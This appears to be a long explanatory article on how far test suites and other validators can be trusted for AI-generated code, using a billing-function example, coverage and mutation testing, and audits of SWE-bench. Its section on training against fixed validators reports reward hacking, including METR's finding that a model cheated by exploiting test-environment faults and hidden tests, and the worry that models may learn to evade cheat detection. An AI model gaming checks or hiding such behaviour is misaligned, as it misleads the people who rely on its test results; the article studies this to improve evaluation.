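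The result varies more between models when mistakes do little harm. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts, but for the Code Llama models it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference. Their calculation also assumes that giving up carries no penalty. A team that has to write the function by hand after the loop fails can justify a few more attempts.

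### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

Iyengar shows that a test suite's false-accept rate depends on the generator, so a rate measured for one generator can't be reused for every other. He used the programs that Stroebl's team had released to calculate how often the original HumanEval tests accept a wrong program. The rate rose almost in step with the model's strength, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. He found the same pattern on MBPP and on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems.

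Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weak models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Both results can hold, although they seem to conflict, because Iyengar measures how many of the wrong programs are accepted, while the earlier study measures how many of the accepted programs are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but it writes far fewer of them. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, and the tests never reject a right program. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, the tests accept 100 right ones and about 14 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 12 percent of accepted programs are wrong. Of 1,000 from the strong model, they accept 900 right ones and 31 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 3 percent are wrong.

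Some validators return a score instead of a verdict, and the team chooses the threshold for acceptance. Iyengar examined 19 models that score answers to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller 8B version. He then set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90 percent of its right answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. Setting a separate threshold for each generator can therefore remove the effect for scored validators. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. The experiment also used only mathematics answers, so it doesn't show whether the fix works as well for code.

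The best threshold also depends on how many attempts remain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, an agent solved 32.5 percent of tasks on its first attempt. Filtering with a scoring model at a threshold of 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the filter rejected some correct programs and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. But he counts a wrong program and no program as equally bad. A strict filter can make sense even for a single attempt when a wrong program is worse than none, as with a billing function that charges customers.

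### What a second validator adds

The acceptance formula is easier to extend when it is written as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-b}{a}.$$

The validator from the first example multiplies the odds that a program is right by $0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6$. A second validator with the same error rates multiplies them by 19.6 again if its errors are independent of the first's. On the hard task, where the generator is right 1 percent of the time, the share of accepted programs that are right then rises from 17 to 80 percent. The chance of finding an accepted program within 50 attempts falls from 95 to 46 percent. Even so, the chance of ending with a right program rises from 16 to 36 percent, and the chance of ending with a wrong one falls from 80 to 9 percent.

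This result depends mostly on the validators being independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to accept a wrong program because the first one did. The table shows what happens if the two validators make some of the same mistakes. A program must pass both, and each still rejects 2 percent of correct programs independently.

| Share of the first validator's false accepts that the second also accepts | Accepted programs that are right, at $p$ = 1% | Accepted programs that are right, at $p$ = 30% |
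|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 28% | 94% |
| 100% | 16% | 89% |

If the second validator accepts everything that fools the first, it adds nothing but a few false rejects.

Language models acting as judges share many mistakes. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each with verdicts from eight model judges. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with only about 15 percent expected from independent judges with the same average error rate. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so an accepted answer was slightly less likely to be right. On a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and made accepted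 answers more likely to be right. A majority vote reinforces the verdict most judges would give, so it helps only where most of them don't make the same mistake.

Cuadron and Gupta had ten current models review finished programs from the chains, half of them wrong. Seven reviewers were lenient, accepting 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs, and three were strict, rejecting 41 to 58 percent of the right ones. For every reviewer, the acceptance rates for right and wrong programs differed by at most 15 percentage points. Even at the favourable end, acceptance by a lenient reviewer that passes 92 percent of right programs and 77 percent of wrong ones would multiply the odds that a program is right by only 1.2. The wrong programs were hard to catch because an agent had already submitted each one as finished, usually after its own tests had passed. A second validator faces the same kind of case,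 since it matters only for programs that have passed the first.

### When the generator writes its own tests

When one model writes both the code and the tests, the same error is especially likely to appear in both. If the model interprets "10 percent off" as "subtract 10", it writes `return price_cents - percent`. Its test will then probably check for 990 cents for a 1,000-cent item, so the wrong function passes.

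In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much the order of coding and testing matters. They had five models solve tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, they picked out the programs that ran but gave wrong results and chose the one that failed the fewest reference tests, so the faults were hard to find. The same model then wrote tests, either in a new conversation that contained only the task description or in the conversation in which it had supposedly just written the faulty code. A test suite detected a fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

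Tests written from the description alone detected 25 percent of the faults, compared with 14 percent for tests that followed faulty code. Both kinds of suite ran about 95 to 99 percent of the code's lines, so a coverage report would have shown no difference. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help when it could see the code. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests' expected results cause the gap, because the model seems to take them from the code instead of the description. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that some tools discard new tests that fail on the current code. This common practice makes the problem worse, because the discarded tests can be the ones that expose the code's faults.

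A model that writes tests in a new conversation doesn't see the faulty code, but it still sees any errors in the request. *Verification Trap* (2026) added to programming tasks the false statement that the input list is already sorted. Models that wrote tests from these descriptions included fewer unsorted lists, the only inputs that could expose a program relying on the statement. Similarly, if the developer had written that discounts never exceed 100 percent, a test writer would have little reason to try a discount of 120 percent.

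A different model may not solve this either. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that two agents may share training data and ways of reasoning, and says experiments are needed to determine whether using different models helps. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, so even people working separately tend to have trouble with the same parts of a problem.

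Tests that a model writes for its own code still catch some mistakes. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' programs passed the models' own tests up to 40 percent more often than the official ones, but still failed some of their own. When the model chose only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected results, the gap shrank to at most 5 percent. A team can therefore let the model propose inputs and take the expected results from another source, such as an older version of the billing program or a person's calculations.

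Self-written tests can also be wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o's test suites for HumanEval were entirely correct for 59 percent of tasks, and for only 48 percent when it wrote up to 20 tests per task. If one test expects the wrong price, every correct function fails, so $b$ is 100 percent and the formula gives zero. Any program that passes is then wrong, and more attempts make it more likely that one will pass.

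Human review doesn't reliably prevent faulty tests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a validator suite, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. If every attempt fails on the same test, someone should check the test before paying for more attempts.

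### Better validators and better generators

One could reply that generators and validators both keep improving. On the hard task, lowering the validator's false-accept rate from 5 to 0.1 percent would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 17 to 91 percent. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes one way to approach that lower rate. An agent searches for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, instead of relying on a fixed list. In one example, it found an input on which a program failed after passing all of the benchmark's tests.

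Claims of very low error rates need a lot of evidence. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that repairs to a code validator cut its false-accept rate from 55.7 percent to zero. Each run used 100 artificial incorrect programs designed around known weaknesses. The set included no correct programs, so a validator that rejects everything would have scored just as well. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-accept rate is below 0.1 percent, a team would need to test about 3,000 representative incorrect programs and find no false accepts.

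Better generators help more directly. If a generator is right 95 percent of the time, about 98 percent of accepted programs are right even with a false-accept rate of 31 percent. For a single change that nobody builds on, retrying with ordinary tests is often good enough. The remaining errors add up when each change builds on the previous one. The ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time. If each of 20 requests independently succeeded with that probability, all 20 would succeed 36 percent of the time. In the experiment, agents completed a whole chain without failing a request or breaking an earlier test in 39 percent of attempts.

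An accurate outside check recovered part of this loss. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent when agents whose work failed hidden tests were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair it. Repeating the message after each failed repair helped further, but the gains shrank quickly. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, eight rounds of the same message raised the share of repaired requests from 30 percent to between 54 and 59 percent, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. This suggests making the validator more informative before allowing more attempts, although naming the tests also makes it easier for a generator to pass them without solving the task.

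When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten at random, chain completion fell by at most 2 points, because the agents nearly always left correct work intact. A team can therefore use a strict validator that sometimes rejects correct programs, as long as it doesn't reject the same correct program every time.

No general limit on attempts follows from these studies, because the rates differ between generators, validators and tasks. A team can measure its own rates on a sample of tasks with known answers. Iyengar's method needed such a sample to choose the generator, the number of attempts and the amount of checking, and on new tasks its best versions came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. The team has to run the sample on the generator it uses, and measure again after a model upgrade.

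## What validators leave unchecked

A false-accept rate measures the share of wrong programs that get past a validator, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them. To find the gaps, many teams look at test coverage, which can mean coverage of a program's code, its behaviour or its requirements. A test suite can cover all of the code and still miss half of the requirements.

### Every line tested, half the rules untested

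Suppose the repair loop has produced this version of the billing function:

```python
def discounted_price(price_cents, percent):
    if percent > 100:
        raise ValueError("discount above 100 percent")
    return price_cents * (100 - percent) // 100
```

It passes the four earlier tests, which use discounts of 10, 15, 0 and 120 percent. Suppose also that the company has four pricing rules: prices round down, discounts above 100 percent are errors, negative discounts are errors, and no item sells for less than 50 cents, the smallest amount the payment provider accepts.

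| Kind of coverage | What it counts | Result for the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code | lines and branches that the tests run | all of them |
| Behaviour | kinds of input that need different treatment (ordinary discount, rounding, zero, above 100, negative, result under 50 cents) | four of six |
| Requirements | pricing rules that at least one test checks | two of four |

With a discount of minus 10 percent, the function charges 1,100 cents for a 1,000-cent item. With 90 percent off 300 cents, it charges 30 cents, and the payment fails. Code coverage can't expose either mistake, because a coverage tool reports only existing lines that no test ran, and the lines that would prevent these mistakes don't exist. If the generator adds both missing rules and nobody adds tests for them, the function becomes correct but its code coverage drops below 100 percent.

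Tools can compute code coverage automatically, which is probably why teams report it most. The other two figures require a person to divide the inputs into kinds or write down the requirements.

Code coverage comes in several strengths, and Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured three of them in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. Decision coverage is the share of branches they run, so full decision coverage requires tests that make every `if` go both ways. Full modified condition coverage requires $2^n$ tests for a decision with $n$ conditions. The line `if percent < 0 or percent > 100` has two conditions and therefore four combinations, one of which can't occur. Ten conditions would give 1,024. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires a closely related measure for the most critical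 software in an aircraft.

All three count the code that runs, and none requires a test to check the result. A test that calls `discounted_price` and discards the return value raises coverage as much as one that checks it.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would catch a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Programmers call these copies mutants and say the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Here are five mutants of the billing function.

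| Change | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `100 - percent` becomes `100 + percent` | discounts raise prices | killed |
| `// 100` becomes `/ 100` | prices can contain fractions of a cent | killed, but only by the 15 percent test |
| `> 100` becomes `> 110` | discounts from 101 to 110 percent give negative prices | survives |
| `> 100` becomes `>= 100` | a discount of exactly 100 percent raises an error | survives |
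| `> 100` becomes `>= 101` | none, if percentages are whole numbers | no test can kill it |

The last one is an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original. Leaving such mutants out gives the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}} = \frac{2}{5-1} = 50\%.$$

The same four tests achieved full code coverage. The two surviving mutants also show which tests to add, because tests at 100 and 101 percent would kill both.

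No procedure can recognise all equivalent mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that the developers' full test suite failed to kill as equivalent. This excluded 35 percent of one program's mutants, some of which probably revealed real gaps in the tests.

Like code coverage, mutation testing doesn't reveal requirements that the code fails to implement. The tool only changes existing code, so no mutant would reveal the missing 50-cent minimum. It also treats the original program as correct, and the tests must pass on that program before the tool can start. If the program is wrong, a high score means that the tests are good at detecting changes to the wrong behavior, including corrections.

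### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. For each suite, they compared code coverage with the share of mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate faults) that it killed, or detected. Their correlation is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage also ranks them by kills, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For Joda Time, a date library, it was between 0.80 and 0.85. But large suites cover more code and kill more mutants, and among suites of equal size the correlation fell to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, one version of the measure fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They concluded that low coverage indicates under-tested code, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

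Another study from the same year compared 250 projects and found a strong correlation. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the contradiction. The team included contributors to both earlier studies. They argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, which seems right for most practical purposes. A developer who wants more coverage gets it by writing more tests, so comparing suites of equal size removes much of the effect the developer cares about.

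*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) finds that the answer to its title question depends on whether the code is already correct. In the study, 11 models wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model saw the fixed version of a method in one run and the buggy version in another. A suite counted as detecting the bug if one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

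When the models were given the fixed code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Mutation score correlated equally strongly with detection. However, both correlations are based on only 13 model settings, and among test suites from a single model, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2. Coverage might therefore help a team choose a model for writing tests, but it is a weak indicator of whether a particular suite is good.

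When the models saw the buggy code, coverage predicted almost nothing in any comparison. A newly generated function belongs in this group because nobody yet knows whether it is correct. In one example, a method should have treated the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different Java type, but the buggy version returned "false". A model that read this version wrote a test requiring "false", so the test runs the faulty line and passes.

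Coverage is also a poor measure of test quality when every suite has nearly full coverage. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100 percent, and its correlation with the mutation score was only 0.11. Coverage can't predict much when it hardly varies, so this result doesn't show that it is useless at lower levels. Suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores (a correlation of -0.31).

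### Repairs that deleted the feature

Gaps in a test suite matter more when software searches for a program that passes the tests. Researchers learned this from automatic program repair, years before language models could write useful code. GenProg, the best-known early tool, copied, moved and deleted lines of a faulty program until all the tests passed. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

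Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined these repairs in 2015 and judged only 2 of the 105 bugs correctly repaired. Mistakes in the scripts that ran the tests had let through many repairs that didn't produce the expected outputs. Most of the others amounted to deleting a feature. For example, if a program crashes while processing a certain kind of image, removing the code for that kind of image stops the crash, and the tests pass if none of them uses the feature. The team then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg.

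In the same year, Edward Smith and colleagues tested repair tools on small student programs, with two independent test suites for each assignment. The tools used one suite to find a repair, and the researchers used the other to judge it. Many repairs passed the first suite but failed part of the second, and some broke behaviour that had worked before. The researchers called this overfitting, the term for a statistical model that matches its data too closely to predict new data well.

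GenProg had no information about what a program was for, whereas a language model can process the bug report and often infers the intended behavior correctly. The 2015 error rates therefore do not apply to current agents. But a test suite still cannot distinguish a correct repair from an incorrect one that gives the same results on the tested inputs.

### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. An agent's patch is accepted if it makes the tests for the requested change pass and breaks none of the tests that already passed. Engineers screened the tasks for faulty tests in 2024, but Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were still flawed.

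OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4 percent of these had serious flaws, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. Most of the flaws cause correct solutions to be rejected.

- In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests demand details that the task never mentions. One task asks for type information in a diagram, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other name fails.
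- In 18.8 percent, the tests check for extra features. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept incorrect work are more likely to be in tasks that models seem to solve, which the audit left out. OpenAI also has an interest in finding false rejects because they lower its own models' scores, although it published examples that others can check.

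A model may also pass because it remembers a published answer, which doesn't help with a company's private billing program. The audit found that every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement coding benchmark and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The Decoder's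 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions instead of working them out.

This second audit also counted tests that let incomplete work pass. The agents found them in 4.1 percent of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4 percent. The gap is plausible because finding a false accept requires a reviewer to think of a test that nobody wrote, whereas a reviewer looking for a false reject can study a failed solution. The true share may be even higher, since nobody examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

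### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 original human patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches this time, so their verdicts are noisy. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent, for example, becomes 50 percent.

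Even after this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

However, not all of the rejected patches were wrong. Some were rejected only for style or for breaking the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others broke different code or failed to solve the reported problem, and only these are strictly false accepts. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the objections, and it draws conclusions only about how informative a passing score is, not about what the models can do.

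### Defects inside the validator

In the validator audit from *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, false rejects far outnumbered the two false accepts. This may be partly because people look for the reason when a program is rejected but rarely examine one that is accepted.

One of the false accepts came from a rule that required a program to pass at least 90 percent of its cases. Twelve passes out of thirteen met the rule, although the thirteenth case came with a proof that the circuit design was wrong. A percentage makes sense for measurements that are allowed to be slightly off, but not where a single failure proves an error.

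In the other case, the task was to write software that simulates fluid flow. The validator gave full marks to a 134-line program that did not simulate anything, because it accepted a quality figure that the program reported about itself instead of calculating the figure from the program's results. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the test could not distinguish these from a program that simulated nothing, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that it could.

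Several of the false rejects came from errors in the expected answers. For some tasks, the researchers had generated those answers with their own reference program, so the reference program always passed when checked against them. One timing error went unnoticed until three models independently produced identical results that contradicted the expected answers. The billing team would run the same risk if it took all its expected prices from an older version of the program, because the new version would have to reproduce any mistakes in the old one to pass. Calculating a few prices by hand would expose such mistakes.

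Agreement between models is only a hint, though. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The software had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it in one place but not the other. The audit therefore recommends checking first that both sides calculate the same quantity.

Their third suggestion is to solve each task exactly as the specification prescribes and check whether the result passes. When they first tried this, four of the required tolerances were stricter than the prescribed method could achieve.

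### Training against a fixed validator

A validator that filters programs removes only the mistakes it can detect. Suppose 30 percent of a generator's programs are correct, 60 percent contain a mistake that the tests catch, and 10 percent contain one that they miss. The tests accept 40 percent of the programs, and a quarter of those are wrong.

Training can make this permanent. Developers often have a language model write many programs, test them, and train the model to make programs like the ones that pass more likely. If training raises the chance of every passing program by the same factor, and continues until every program the model writes passes, the example changes as follows.

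| | Right | Wrong, and the tests catch it | Wrong, and the tests miss it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| After training | 75% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The generator has improved a great deal and is now right 75 percent of the time. But undetected mistakes are two and a half times as common as before, and the tests no longer show any sign of them.

The real ratio can be worse than three to one. A correct solution usually helps with one task, whereas a habit that satisfies many validators without solving the task is rewarded repeatedly. Training can therefore favour the habit without any intention on the model's part, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

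METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. It defines cheating as trying to score well by exploiting faults in the test environment or using approaches that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated those attempts.

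| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

One scoring decision changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest could overstate or understate the model's ability. It counts cheating that METR failed to detect as success, which makes it too high. But the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried, which would make the figure too low. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

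The software that detects cheating is also a validator with gaps, so using it to train the next model may not stop the cheating. METR says it would be more worried if future models appeared to cheat much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

### "It passed every check, so it is safe to ship"

This argument sounds complete, but it relies on several premises that people rarely state.

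1. The checks examined exactly the program that will ship, and each returned a real verdict. Software can establish this with a recorded hash and by failing closed.
2. Each check is right about what it examines. This is less certain than it sounds, given the SWE-bench audits. A team can test its validator on programs that it already knows to be right or wrong.
3. The checks cover every requirement. In the billing task they cover two rules out of four, and the team can know this only because it wrote the rules down.
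4. The written requirements include everything that could cause harm. No tool can confirm this. Even a proof covers only what its specification says.
5. The program will run under the conditions of the test. One old setting on the billing server can be enough to make this false.

If all five were true, the conclusion would follow. In most companies the first is achievable, the second and third are partly true, and the last two are matters of judgement.

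People who use the argument often mean only that programs which passed these checks have seldom caused trouble. That record is a reasonable basis for many decisions. If 2,000 accepted changes led to four serious failures, the team can expect roughly one serious failure in 500 changes and decide whether to accept that rate, as it certainly can for a change to the colour of a button.

However, such a record, like a false-accept rate, doesn't carry over to a new model, especially one trained on similar tests, even though every check would still show the same green mark.

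### Hidden tests and adversarial search

A hidden test is one that the generator never sees, so the generator can't write code to fit it. If programs pass 95 percent of the visible tests but only 80 percent of equally difficult hidden ones, the 15-point gap is a rough estimate of overfitting. In the training example above, good hidden tests would show 75 percent where the visible ones show 100.

This works only while the tests stay hidden. SWE-bench also withholds its tests from the agent during a task, but the projects are public, and models have learned some of the answers in training. Some of the cheating that METR detected targeted hidden tests, so these must be isolated from the agent like the rest of the validator. Using hidden tests in a retry loop also makes them a less reliable measure. Even if the loop receives only a "failed" result, it tries something else, and after enough attempts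 it has selected a program for passing the hidden tests too. A team should therefore keep one set of tests only for measurement and never send its results back to the generator.

Hidden tests can have the same gaps as visible ones. All 28 defects in the software-revival study were in hidden validators.

Adversarial search looks for inputs that expose the gaps. The agent in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* receives a problem and two candidate programs. It runs them, studies the results and writes a small program that produces a test input. In training, it received a reward of 1 if the two candidates gave different outputs for that input, 0 if they agreed, and -1 if the input broke the rules of the problem. To choose among 64 candidates, the software runs them all on many such inputs and picks the one that most often gives the most common output.

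The choice of inputs made a big difference. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, using 16 inputs from the official tests to select programs gave better results than using 64 random ones. The agent's own inputs worked even better on that set, but slightly worse than the official ones on two others. The paper reports improvements of up to 10 to 15 percentage points over strong earlier methods. However, competition problems have precisely stated rules, unlike most requests at work.

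The search finds inputs on which the candidates disagree, and a vote then decides which output is right. In the billing task, the search would find inputs that the candidates round differently. A vote would choose the more common rounding, but it would be better to show the developer the example. If all the candidates omit the 50-cent minimum, they agree on every input, and the search doesn't find the error.

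### Independent specifications and sampled review

Catching mistakes that all candidates share requires information from outside the generator. Someone who has not seen the code can list the pricing rules, ideally before the code exists, and the tests can be based on that list. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Models detected more faults when they wrote tests from the description alone than after seeing faulty code, and the timing error in the software-revival study went undetected because the expected answers had no independent source. Neither result measures how much an independent specification would help in an ordinary company. Writing one also takes time, and the person who writes it can forget the same rule as everyone else.

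A team can also have people review a random sample of accepted programs. If 4 percent of accepted programs are wrong, a sample of 50 has an 87 percent chance ($1 - 0.96^{50}$) of including at least one of them. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 is still consistent with an error rate of about 3 percent. These figures hold only if the sample is random. The team can separately review changes it considers risky, such as large ones or those that passed only after many attempts.

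These calculations assume that reviewers recognise wrong programs. However, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had already accepted, and OpenAI's two groups of reviewers disagreed by a factor of two about weak tests. A team can roughly correct for missed mistakes by adding programs with known mistakes to the review. If reviewers catch half of those and find 2 wrong programs among 100 ordinary ones, the true number is probably nearer 4.

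Sampling measures the error rate but does not catch errors in programs outside the sample. Its main benefit is that people can notice kinds of mistakes that no existing test checks for. The team can then write a test for each kind and run it on every program it has already accepted.

### Writing down what nobody checked

The cheapest remedy is a short statement that accompanies the program to the commit boundary. For the billing function, it might read:

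- Checked: prices for discounts of 0, 10 and 15 percent, an error at 120 percent, no changes outside `discounted_price`.
- Not checked: negative discounts, the 50-cent minimum, speed, the programs that call this function.
- Assumed: prices and percentages are whole numbers, and prices are never negative.

The second line can prompt a reviewer to ask for two more tests before the function reaches customers, which the green mark alone would not have done.

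There is little direct evidence that statements of what was not checked reduce errors, and a team that produces hundreds of changes a day will soon stop reading them if they all look alike. Software can help by comparing the list of requirements with the list of tests and printing only the requirements that have no test. The generator can suggest further entries, but it should not write the statement alone, since it may omit the same rules it omitted from the code. A payment provider's 50-cent minimum can be listed as "not checked" only if somebody has told the team about it.
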